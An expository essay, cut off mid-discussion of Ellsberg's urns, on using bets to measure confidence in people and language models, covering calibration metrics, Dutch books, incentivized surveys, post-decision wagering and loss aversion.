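# Betting as a test of confidence in people and in language models

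## What a bet can show about confidence

A bet is an agreement in which one person pays another depending on whether a claim turns out to be true. Someone who says a train will be late but refuses to bet on it at even money has some doubt, while someone who will risk nine dollars to win one appears to be very sure. For about a century, philosophers and statisticians have used this connection between bets and confidence to measure how strongly people believe something, and psychologists have used bets and confidence ratings to test whether people know how often they are right.

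Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models can make fluent assertions, which sound confident regardless of how likely they are to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Betting may be a way to test a model's confidence without relying on its wording, since a model that can judge, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right should accept bets on good terms and decline bets on bad ones.

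### Price and credence

A credence is how likely a person or system thinks a claim is, as a number from 0 to 1. The stake is what the bettor loses if the claim is false. Bookmakers quote odds, which compare the stake with the possible winnings. Prediction markets quote a price, which is easier to work with. The bettor pays a price p for a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so the stake is p and the possible winnings are 1 − p. The price equivalent to given odds is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the winnings. Someone who risks $3 to win $1 is in effect paying 3/(3 + 1), or 75 cents, for a $1 contract.

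Suppose the bettor's credence is c. By her own lights she has a chance c of gaining 1 − p and a chance 1 − c of losing p, so her expected gain (the average over many such bets, if her credence is right) is

c(1 − p) − (1 − c)p = c − p.

If a contract pays $1 when a claim is true, a person with a credence of 0.7 in the claim expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying it at 60 cents, and to lose 10 cents on average by buying it at 80 cents. Her indifference point is 70 cents, where she expects to break even. If only expected money matters to her, the highest price she should accept, in dollars, equals her credence, c. A person who dislikes risk, or who minds losses more than she enjoys gains, will have a lower limit.

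The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti turned this result into a definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states it, a person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. The unit is utility, meaning how much an outcome matters to her, because a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The definition also assumes exactly one such price. The encyclopedia notes that there may be none, because some people refuse to bet at all. Others would buy only below 60 cents and sell only above 75, perhaps because their opinion is vague.

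A single bet only sets an upper or lower bound on the bettor's credence. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a claim is true. If she buys it at 60 cents, her credence in the claim is at least 0.6, and if she then refuses to buy another at 80 cents, it is at most 0.8. Narrowing that range requires offering her prices between 60 and 80 cents.

### Answering a question as a bet

Nobody needs a bookmaker to run this test. An exam that deducts marks for wrong answers will do, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint by Kalai's team, lists several that work or have worked this way, among them India's engineering and medical entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost L points, and a blank earn 0. For a candidate with credence c in her answer, the expected score from answering is

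c − (1 − c)L,

which is zero or better when c is at least L/(1 + L). The odds conversion gives the same number, since the candidate is staking L points to win 1.

With L = 1, answering raises the expected score when credence is above 50%. With L = 9 the threshold is 90%, and with L = 100 it is 100/101, or about 99%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used this last penalty when it gave language models grade-school mathematics problems and told them that a wrong answer would lose 100 points and "I don't know" would lose none. With L = 0 the threshold is zero. Most tests of language models use this rule, because they count right answers and treat a blank as a miss. A guess can then raise the score but never lower it, so giving an answer is no evidence of confidence, even if the answer sounds confident.

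The rule has other equivalent forms. Kalai and colleagues reward abstention (declining to answer) instead of punishing error. If a blank earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a candidate should answer only when she is more than 75% sure, just as she should when a wrong answer loses 3 points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same payoffs as the $1 contract. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and abstaining earns zero. Answering is therefore like buying the contract at 85 cents, and the expected score is the credence minus 0.85.

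If a model answers a question at L = 1 and abstains on it at L = 9, this shows that its credence lies between 50% and 90% only if the model is applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, breaks this condition into three requirements: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. A high rate of abstention establishes only the first. In twelve versions of small open models, Moon found that adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point.

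Moon also uses a check that needs no answer key. If a model follows the rule and its credence stays the same as the threshold rises, it should never decline a question at the lower threshold and then answer it at the higher one. A model that does this either isn't following the rule or changed its credence with the threshold. Passing the check doesn't prove that a model follows the rule.

### Being sure, acting on it, and being right

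The word "confidence" is used for three properties that don't always occur together. A person may be surer of some claims than of others, she may act according to those degrees of confidence, and the degrees may match how often she is right. A bettor can have the first two properties without the third, as the following invented record shows. Ruth forecasts thirty claims and buys a $1 contract on each, always at the highest price her credence allows.

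| Ruth's credence | Price she pays | Number of claims | Came true | Average result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0.50 | 10 | 4 | −$0.10 |
| 0.70 | $0.70 | 10 | 5 | −$0.20 |
| 0.90 | $0.90 | 10 | 6 | −$0.30 |

Ruth's confidence is graded, and her money follows it to the cent. Nobody could accuse her of saying one thing and betting another. Yet she spends $21, gets back $15, and loses most where she is surest. Her bets are good evidence of what she believes and poor evidence of what is true. (The opposite failure is also possible. A weather forecaster whose probabilities are excellent, and who never carries an umbrella whatever they are, has the third property and lacks the second.)

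Ruth is not calibrated. If she were, about 80% of the claims she holds with 80% confidence would be true. Calibration has a weak and a strong form. In the review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a person counts as calibrated if she thinks she got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right and she did. The statistician Philip Dawid required a weather forecaster to be right at every level, so that it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain, and so on. A forecaster who gives 90% to one set of claims and 10% to an equally large set, when half of each set is true, is right on average but badly wrong about both sets.

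Calibration error measures how far someone falls short of calibration in Dawid's stronger sense. Researchers group claims by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Ruth's gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so her calibration error is 0.20. Calibration error doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so researchers also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. Ruth's is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% across eleven models, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

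Brier (1950) introduced the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between each credence and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Ruth's Brier score is 0.29. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her true credence.

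Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, whatever numbers the forecaster uses. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Ruth scores 0.59, slightly better than chance.

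Now suppose that Ruth lowers all her confidence ratings, writing 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 where she used to write 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Her calibration error falls to zero and her Brier score improves to 0.24. Her AUROC stays the same because the claims are still in the same order. *Measuring metacognitive performance* says the advantage of AUROC over simpler measures is that it is unaffected by whether someone generally prefers high or low ratings. Plain correlations between confidence and accuracy lack this advantage, as Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition*.

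A lazier forecaster could write 0.5 for all thirty claims. Half of them are true, so her calibration error is also zero, and her Brier score of 0.25 is better than Ruth's original 0.29, although she has no idea which claims are true. Something similar happens in real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the confidence that small Qwen2.5 models stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 matched questions, stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the overall success rate of 28%. Agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating questions with different success rates, and it had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a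 model's confidence distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones.

### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

A researcher can compare a person's bet with the confidence the person reports, and a language model's bet with more than one measure of its confidence.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, and the answer is called stated confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models to end their analysis of a forecasting question with a probability between 0 and 1. This method works on any model that can follow the instruction, but the result depends on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The two sets of replies barely correlated (0.13, where 1 would mean the same ranking),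 and nearly nine in ten of the numbers were 90 or higher.

Another method measures confidence from the probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words, rather than from what the model says about its confidence. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "T" and "F" before the model picks one. If "T" has 0.6 and "F" has 0.2, the token-probability confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Companies do not always give the access this requires. Michael and colleagues could get no usable token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek's models. They also warn that if a model has reasoned its way to "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes very probable next, mainly because the model has just written it. The number then measures agreement with the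 preceding sentence more than the chance of being right.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so their answers vary between runs. Pal and colleagues drew 100 answers per question and measured confidence as the share that matched the answer the model gives with the randomness turned off. A second model judged the matches, because "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" are the same answer in different words. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a family of methods that group samples by meaning for this reason. Sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many runs per question, and it measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake a hundred times gets a confidence of 1.

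How well calibrated a model appears depends on how researchers measure its confidence. In the experiments of Pal and colleagues, average calibration error was 0.428 for token probabilities, 0.127 for stated confidence and 0.117 for sampling, though each average covers a different mix of tasks and models. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was only slightly better calibrated than token probabilities on the models where they could measure both. These results don't support a general ranking of the methods. The disagreement between methods also makes betting tests harder to interpret. When a model's bet contradicts its measured confidence, the bet may be at fault, or the researcher may have measured the confidence wrongly. Pal and colleagues take both explanations seriously, and they add that a model may have no single fixed confidence that its words or bets could express.

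## The case that bets reveal belief better than words

When a person's words and bets disagree, many philosophers and economists trust the bets, because people lose nothing by misreporting their confidence in words. A football fan may say his team is certain to win, and a nervous student may say she is only guessing, but their choices when offered a contract at various prices may show that the fan has a credence of 0.4 and the student one of 0.9. Some philosophers have even held that believing a claim to a certain degree simply is being ready to act on it at certain odds.

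### Belief as readiness to act

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey defended this idea in "Truth and Probability", a 1926 essay published in 1931, a year after his death. Gillies reconstructs the argument in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something. He allowed that an electrical instrument might conceivably do this, but nobody has one. He then considered introspection, since a strong belief might come with a strong feeling of conviction whose intensity the person could report.

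Ramsey rejected the idea that the strength of a belief is the strength of a feeling, for two reasons. Feelings are hard to put numbers on, and they are often missing where belief is strongest, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted." Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread. He believes very firmly that it will nourish him and not poison him, but he eats it without feeling anything in particular about it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it, and that the traditional way of measuring this, by offering bets and finding the lowest odds the person will take, is basically sound.

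Ramsey argued that people bet all the time, even if they seldom gamble. Anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they thought it unlikely enough. If he is right, a person who says how sure she feels is describing her own readiness to act, and she can get that wrong, much as she can be wrong about how brave she would be in a fire.

De Finetti reached the same theory independently. He had a full version by April 1928, was the first to publish, in 1930, and set the theory out at length in *La prévision* (1937). Gillies illustrates the idea behind it with a share dealer who is asked what a share is worth. The dealer has a reason to name a high figure to a buyer and a low one to a seller, but he has neither reason if he must name the figure before learning whether he will be buying or selling.

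The betting procedure works the same way. Mr B names a price for a contract that pays $1 if some event happens. Ms A, a psychologist, then decides whether he must buy at that price or sell at it, and how many contracts. Suppose his credence is 0.7. If he names 60 cents, she can make him sell for 60 cents something he values at 70. If he names 80 cents, she can make him buy at 80. Only at 70 cents can neither choice hurt him, by his own lights. (The incentive depends on his guarding against the worse choice. If he knew that Ms A would toss a coin to decide, every price would break even on average, because whatever he gained by buying too cheaply he would lose by selling too cheaply.)

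Ramsey and de Finetti disagreed about what the stakes should be. Ramsey preferred utility to money, because large sums matter more to some people than to others and people may not bother to think about tiny ones. De Finetti's early papers used money, and Gillies sides with him. On this view, the sum should be large enough to make the bettor think but too small to damage their finances. De Finetti did something like this with his students, who named prices on the results of Italian football games. He invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best because he knew more about football than anyone else there.

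De Finetti admitted that an exact number for a belief is a fiction, though a useful one for calculation. A more serious limit, according to Gillies, is that betting can't measure belief in a universal scientific law. No finite run of observations would ever let a person who bet on such a law collect.

### The Dutch book

A person can say she is 70% sure that a claim is true and 50% sure that it is false, and the conversation will probably carry on. But if she pays $0.70 for a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true, and $0.50 for another that pays $1 if it is false, she spends $1.20 to receive $1 and loses $0.20 either way.

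| | Result on A (cost $0.70) | Result on not-A (cost $0.50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +$0.30 | −$0.50 | −$0.20 |
| A is false | −$0.70 | +$0.50 | −$0.20 |

She has spent $1.20 and exactly one contract will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Each purchase was nonetheless fair by her own estimate, since each price equalled her credence.

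She is also sure to lose money if her prices are too low. If she values A at 40 cents and not-A at 50, a bookmaker can buy both contracts from her for 90 cents and collect $1. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1, which is what probability theory requires of a claim and its negation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general result that if someone's prices break any of the basic axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss to one side. The axioms are that no probability is negative, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse, which is roughly that no such set exists if the prices obey the axioms. De Finetti called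 such prices coherent.

The fault in incoherent prices can't lie in the money a person will actually lose, because she can refuse to bet or get lucky. If the bookmaker in the table took the wrong side of both bets, she would gain 20 cents for certain, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has used this symmetry to build a mock "Czech Book" argument for breaking the axioms. Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and the table shows why. The two contracts together are worth exactly $1 in every possible case, but she paid $1.20 for them because she bought them separately.

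Mathematics is a harder case for the view. Suppose someone must name a price for a bet that pays $1 if a difficult mathematical statement is true, and she has no idea whether it is. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. But if the statement is true, it is necessarily true, and any price below $1 exposes her to a sure loss. She may do better to name $0 or $1, since she then has a chance of being exactly right, but her price would be a poor guide to her confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the similar point that even where it is irrational to post incoherent prices, it may not be irrational to have incoherent credences.

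Coherence also doesn't show that prices are accurate. Ruth, the invented forecaster who lost $6 on thirty contracts, could have priced every claim and its negation to add up to $1 and still lost $6. But the Dutch book can check confidence without anyone knowing which claims are true, which is one reason to try it on language models as well as people.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

None of this shows that real people's answers change when something is at stake. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from American political surveys, in which supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy as healthier than opponents do. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. In a 1988 national survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

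The Democrats may have believed what they said. They may also have been cheering for their side, or guessing that things had gone badly under a president they disliked. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried to separate these explanations by paying people for correct answers. They ran two experiments on nationally representative samples, with 618 people completing the first in 2004 and 1,511 the second in 2008. Each experiment asked five factual questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. The first offered a random group $1 per correct answer. The second offered one group $2 per correct answer and gave another group no payment but a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. Time limits made it harder to look up answers.

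The researchers measured partisan bias as the percentage of errors that flattered the respondent's party minus the percentage that were unflattering to it. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president during both experiments, so putting unemployment too low was a flattering error for a Republican and an unflattering one for a Democrat. Across both experiments, bias was 11.5 percentage points among unpaid partisans and 6.1 points among paid ones, a fall of almost half. Correct answers rose from 32.3% to 36.5%.

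The second experiment allows a comparison between money and the message:

| Group (2008) | Flattering errors | Correct | Unflattering errors | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Unpaid message | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

The estimates are rough (the fall of 6.1 points under payment has a standard error of 3.8), but other findings support the same conclusion. Without incentives, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers, which would be surprising if bias came from ignorance. With incentives, that link disappeared. Incentives made no difference among people who knew little about politics. We would expect this pattern if informed partisans often knew the unwelcome fact, or could have worked it out, and preferred not to give it.

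Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, got similar results with different questions and samples. They ran one experiment within a large election survey in 2008 and another in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Prior and colleagues report that payment reduced the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half. The 2012 experiment also paid some people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. This payment gives people with low credence a reason to admit it, when they might otherwise guess along party lines. Some of the remaining gap therefore seems to have come from people who knew they didn't have the answer.

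Paid answers may not be sincere either, because payment rewards agreement with the researchers' answer key. A respondent who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures still earns $2 by giving the official one, so her unpaid answer is the honest one. Other people may suspect themselves of bias and lean too far the other way. Prior and colleagues acknowledge that this overcorrecting is possible, and their table shows some sign of it. With the unpaid message, correct answers rose by only 0.3 points while unflattering errors rose by 3.2, so people who read it mostly exchanged flattering errors for unflattering ones. With payment, the fall in flattering errors was matched mainly by a rise in correct answers. That is better evidence that people had known more than they said, but the difference between the two treatments could easily be due to chance.

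The message also poses a problem for the betting view, because it reduced bias about as much as $2 an answer did, without any payment. Money may have worked mainly by giving people a reason to take the question seriously, which a polite request can also do. The payments also weren't full bets, because nobody lost anything by being wrong. So the partisan experiments are good evidence that ordinary survey answers misstate what people think, but they don't measure how sure anyone is.

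### Betting on a decision just made

In experiments published in 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey used real wagers to test whether people can make accurate decisions without being aware that they are accurate. The neuroscientist Christof Koch described the work that year in *Betting on Consciousness*, in Scientific American. In each trial, the participant makes a decision, such as whether a pattern was on the screen, and then places a small or large bet on it before learning whether it was right. She wins the amount she bet if the decision was right and loses it otherwise. Researchers call this kind of bet a post-decision wager.

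These bets pay even money, so if she has credence c in her decision, her expected gain from a bet of w is (2c − 1)w. When c is above 1/2, the expected gain grows with the bet, so someone who cares only about expected winnings should bet high on anything better than a pure guess.

The first participant was G.Y., a man with blindsight. A car accident had damaged the parts of his brain that process vision. He could often detect or locate things in the affected part of his visual field, but insisted that he saw nothing and was guessing. He judged correctly whether a faint striped pattern was present in 70% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, yet he bet high on only 48% of his correct decisions. He bet high when he consciously saw the stimulus, so he evidently understood the game.

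In the next experiment, healthy people memorised strings of letters such as XMTVR, then learned that the strings followed complicated rules and judged whether new strings followed them too. They were right 81% of the time and could rarely explain why. They bet high after 45% of their correct decisions and 32% of their wrong ones.

Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, reports that participants in this task could bet 1 or 2 units on each decision. Betting high every time would have earned an average of 1.24 units per decision. At the reported rates, participants earned about 0.92, so their caution lost them roughly a quarter of the available winnings. The same rates imply that they were right about 86% of the time when they bet high and 78% when they bet low, so their bets distinguished right decisions from wrong ones only slightly (an AUROC of about 0.57). They would have earned more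 by betting high on the decisions where they bet low.

The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks that win or lose them money. Two of the decks are profitable in the long run. Participants bet on each card before turning it over. Nearly all of them came to favour the profitable decks, but they usually drew at least 30 cards from those decks before betting aggressively.

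Persaud and his colleagues called the wager an objective measure of awareness because it doesn't depend on a participant's description of her own mind. Persaud gives two arguments for preferring it. The first is that people may not bother to report their confidence precisely, or may keep quiet out of embarrassment, and money gives them a reason to use what they know. The second is that "Did you see it?" and a confidence of 8 out of 10 mean different things to different people, while a participant who places a bet only needs to understand the bet.

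There is good evidence that the form of a question matters. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia whom he had pricked with a pin hidden in his hand. She later pulled her hand away from him but denied remembering the pin. When he kept asking why, she said that you never know who might have a pin in his hand. In studies of the Iowa task, one group of researchers asked open-ended questions and concluded that players chose well before they knew the good strategy, while another asked for more quantitative answers and concluded that players knew it all along.

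A strong point in favour of bets is that questions may create the awareness they are supposed to measure. In one version of the Iowa task, Persaud and his colleagues stopped participants every tenth trial to ask them everything they knew about the game, and the delay between choosing well and betting well disappeared.

The results give less support to the idea that bets expose false words. G.Y. said he was guessing and bet roughly as if he were, so neither his words nor his bets reflected his accuracy. Ted Ruffman and his colleagues found something similar in three-year-olds, who predicted where a character in a story would go and then bet counters that they could exchange for stickers. The children tended to bet high on spoken predictions that were wrong, even though their eyes moved to the right place. In both cases, the bets matched what the person would have said, and the information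 that guided the eyes or the forced choice had little effect on them. Ramsey's test doesn't settle which of these actions shows the belief. Critics of the method also soon pointed out that a low bet isn't always a sign of doubt, because some people hate to lose.

One clear advantage of bets over words is that an animal without language can bet. Shields and colleagues (2005) had rhesus monkeys make a perceptual judgement and then choose how much to risk on it, and the monkeys tended to risk more when they were right. Monkeys can't repeat phrases they have heard about being fairly sure, so a kind of confidence that doesn't depend on words must guide their bets. It might be a graded sense of how well they have judged, or a learned habit of risking less on the kinds of picture that have lost them rewards before.

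## Why a bet may not show what a person believes

A person who turns down a bet may doubt the claim, but she may also hate losing money, distrust the bookmaker, think gambling is wrong, or feel foolish betting on something she knows little about. Critics of the betting test argue that every bet reflects both a person's confidence and attitudes like these, and that an observer who sees only the bet can't tell how much each contributed. Even an honest, sensible person who wants to win can bet in a way that misrepresents how sure she is.

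### When losses hurt more than gains please

Suppose Nora is 65% sure of a claim, and someone offers her an even-money bet of $10 on it. Her expected gain is 0.65 × $10 − 0.35 × $10 = $3. But Nora is loss averse, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much to her as an equal gain, which is a typical estimate. She therefore weighs 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 in favour of the bet against 0.35 × 22.5 ≈ 7.9 against it, and declines. She would accept only if her credence c were greater than 2.25(1 − c), which means above about 69%. An observer who assumed that she cared only about expected money would conclude that she thought the claim more likely false than true.

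Prices mislead in the same way. Nora would pay at most 45 cents for a contract worth $1 if the claim is true, and she would sell one for no less than 81 cents. Her opinion is exact, even though a gap like that can be a sign of a vague one.

In de Finetti's procedure, the bettor names a price and someone else decides whether she buys or sells. Nora would give the right answer, 65 cents, because buying and selling look equally bad to her at that price, and any other price makes one of them worse. But because both look bad, she would rather not bet at all, so the procedure works only if she has to bet.

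Participants in the 2007 wagering experiments had to bet, but they chose between a small and a large stake, and the 69% threshold applies to that choice too. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher raised this objection soon afterwards, as Persaud recounts. Someone who is purely guessing has an expected gain of zero whichever stake she picks, so expected gain can't explain why guessers would bet low, but loss aversion can. Loss aversion also gives people a reason to bet low when they are 60% or 65% sure, so a low bet doesn't show that they think they are guessing.

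G.Y., the man with blindsight, judged well but often bet low. Colin Clifford and his colleagues showed that a model could reproduce his results even if it used the same visual evidence for the judgement and the wager. Persaud answers that if G.Y. used the same evidence for both, it is hard to explain why he used it well when judging but badly when betting, unless he was unaware of it. But his bets could be explained just as well if he needed strong evidence before he would risk the larger stake.

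### Raising the stake while the evidence stays the same

If bets measured only confidence, people with equally good evidence should bet high equally often, however much money is at stake. Fleming and Dolan (2010) tested this in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* by varying the stakes and the quality of the evidence separately.

They started from signal detection theory, which treats perception as a noisy measurement. In their task, a string of four letters flashes up and the participant decides whether it was a word. Each flash gives her some amount of evidence, and she answers "word" if the amount is above a cut-off and "non-word" if it is below. Because the evidence is noisy, she sometimes gets it wrong, mostly when the evidence falls close to the cut-off. The further the evidence is from the cut-off on either side, the more likely she is to be right, so she can use that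 distance to decide how much to bet. In terms of her credence c that she was right, she should bet high when

c/(1 − c) > (extra pain of losing the high wager)/(extra pleasure of winning it).

In the model, the pleasure of winning an amount V is V^r and the pain of losing it is s × V^t, where s is the loss-aversion multiplier. The exponents r and t are both below 1, so each further pound matters less. A further assumption is that t is larger than r, so the pain of losing grows faster with the amount than the pleasure of winning does.

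If, to take invented values, s is 2, r is 0.7, t is 0.9 and the low wager is 50p, the participant should bet high from 71% confidence when the high wager is £1 and from 77% when it is £10. If the exponents were equal, the threshold would be 67% at every stake. The multiplier s therefore makes people cautious in general, and the difference between the exponents r and t makes them more cautious as the stake rises.

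Thirteen people each completed 2,880 trials over two days. Fleming and Dolan first found how long each person needed to see the letters to be right 79% of the time. They then showed the letters for that long, for 80% of that time or for half of it, in random order. After each decision, the participant bet either 50p or a higher amount, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block. Only one randomly chosen trial per block counted for money, which made the larger stakes affordable.

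People told words from non-words equally well whether £1 or £10 was at stake. But the larger the high wager, the less often they chose it after a correct decision, even for the letters that were easiest to see. Most of the change came from how sure people had to be before they risked the larger sum, so the same evidence and accuracy produced different bets. The researchers who tested G.Y. could probably have made him bet high more or less often by changing the stakes, without changing what he saw.

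If stakes affected only the criterion, a researcher could ignore how often people bet high and look only at discrimination. The model predicted that larger stakes would leave discrimination almost unchanged or improve it slightly. But for the hardest displays, the researchers' measure of discrimination, which is zero when bets carry no information, fell from 0.91 with £1 wagers to 0.50 with £10 wagers. If the evidence follows normal curves, this is roughly equivalent to a drop in AUROC from 0.74 to 0.64. Fleming and Dolan suggest that large sums may disturb people's monitoring of their own performance, but they note that this might be expected to harm the word judgements as well, and it didn't.

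The loss-aversion multiplier that best fitted each person's bets ranged from 1.94 to 4.53, with an average of 2.74, so two people who make the same bet may have different credences. Nora's top price of 45 cents corresponds to a credence of 65% only because her multiplier is 2.25. With a multiplier of 1.94, the same price would mean a credence of about 61%, and with 4.53, about 79%.

Thirteen people is a small sample, but each of them bet at every stake, so differences between people can't explain the effect. The evidence that loss aversion in particular caused it is weaker. Fleming and Dolan found that a model with the loss-aversion multiplier fit the data much better than one without it, but other reasons for being wary of a £10 bet could fit the data too.

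### Wagers, words and cards

Anil Seth's note *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008) argues that a wager on a decision measures what a person thinks of her own performance, not what she consciously perceives. Someone might see a blurred shape vividly and still bet low because she can't tell whether it is a cat or a dog. Someone else might see nothing but bet high because she has noticed that her guesses keep winning. Persaud quotes Seth's conclusion that for measuring consciousness directly, "no behavioral measure, subjective or objective, is up to the job." Persaud, McLeod and Cowey replied in *Commentary to Note by Seth* (2008) that experiments show what wagering measures.

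The objection is serious for research on consciousness but much less so for research on confidence, because a test of confidence is meant to measure how likely a person thinks she is to be right. Whether wagers measure this better than words do is an empirical question.

In *Gambling on the unconscious*, Dienes and Seth (2009) compared betting with stated confidence, using the letter-string task from the 2007 experiments, in which people judge whether new strings follow hidden rules. Forty students bet one or two sweets on each judgement, winning or losing that number. Another thirty said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Their instructions defined guessing as knowing nothing, so that flipping a coin would have been just as good. The two groups' judgements were about equally accurate, at 65% and 67%.

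Most of the students also said how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £10, and for one with the same chance of winning £100. Someone who cares only about expected money would pay £1 for the first and £10 for the second. The less a student was willing to pay, the more risk-averse the researchers considered her.

In the wagering group, the more risk-averse students placed bets that were worse at separating their right judgements from their wrong ones (willingness to pay and discrimination had a correlation of 0.52). In the group that used words, the researchers found no reliable link between risk aversion and discrimination. Betting could therefore make a risk-averse student seem to know less about her own accuracy than she does.

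Dienes and Seth then tried a form of betting in which nobody could lose anything. Another thirty students made judgements, and after each one they shuffled two face-down cards, one marked "SWEET" and the other "NO SWEET", and picked one. They then chose whether to receive a sweet if their judgement was right or if their card was marked "SWEET". If a sweet is worth u to a student and her credence in her judgement is c, the expected value of betting on the judgement is c × u and that of betting on the card is 0.5 × u. She should therefore choose the judgement whenever c is above 0.5, however much she likes sweets or hates losing them.

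| How students showed confidence | Share of judgements with low confidence | Gain in accuracy from low to high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Betting one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points |
| Saying "guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Choosing the card or their own judgement | 28% | 17 points |

Words did at least as well as wagers. The difference between them (15.2 points for words, 10.5 for wagers) could be due to chance, but the data rule out an advantage for wagers of more than about 2 points. Persaud and his colleagues had used real money, £1 or £2 a bet, and got a gain of only about 8 points, so the use of sweets instead of money is unlikely to explain why wagers did no better than words. The card method did about as well as words, and its results were almost uncorrelated with risk aversion (0.04).

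These results count against the ordinary wager, but not against betting in general. Betting on the card also made it quite clear what students meant by a guess, which is an advantage because people use the word loosely. But when students chose the card over their own judgement, that judgement was still right 58% of the time, so their bets didn't reflect everything that guided their judgements, even with no possibility of loss. Overgaard, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) argued that asking people directly about their experience measures consciousness better than either method.

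### Choices that fit no credence

Loss aversion distorts the level of confidence that a researcher infers from a bet, but the person still has one to measure. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets for which people seem to have no single level of confidence. Loss aversion doesn't explain this, because no one can lose money on these bets.

One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn. But Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, reports that most would rather bet on the 50–50 urn than the unknown one, whether they are betting on red or on black.

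If these choices revealed credences, red and black would both have to be more likely in the 50–50 urn than in the unknown one. That is impossible, since the chances of red and black add up to 1 in each urn. An observer who saw only one of the choices would have wrongly inferred a low credence in drawing that color from the unknown urn.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

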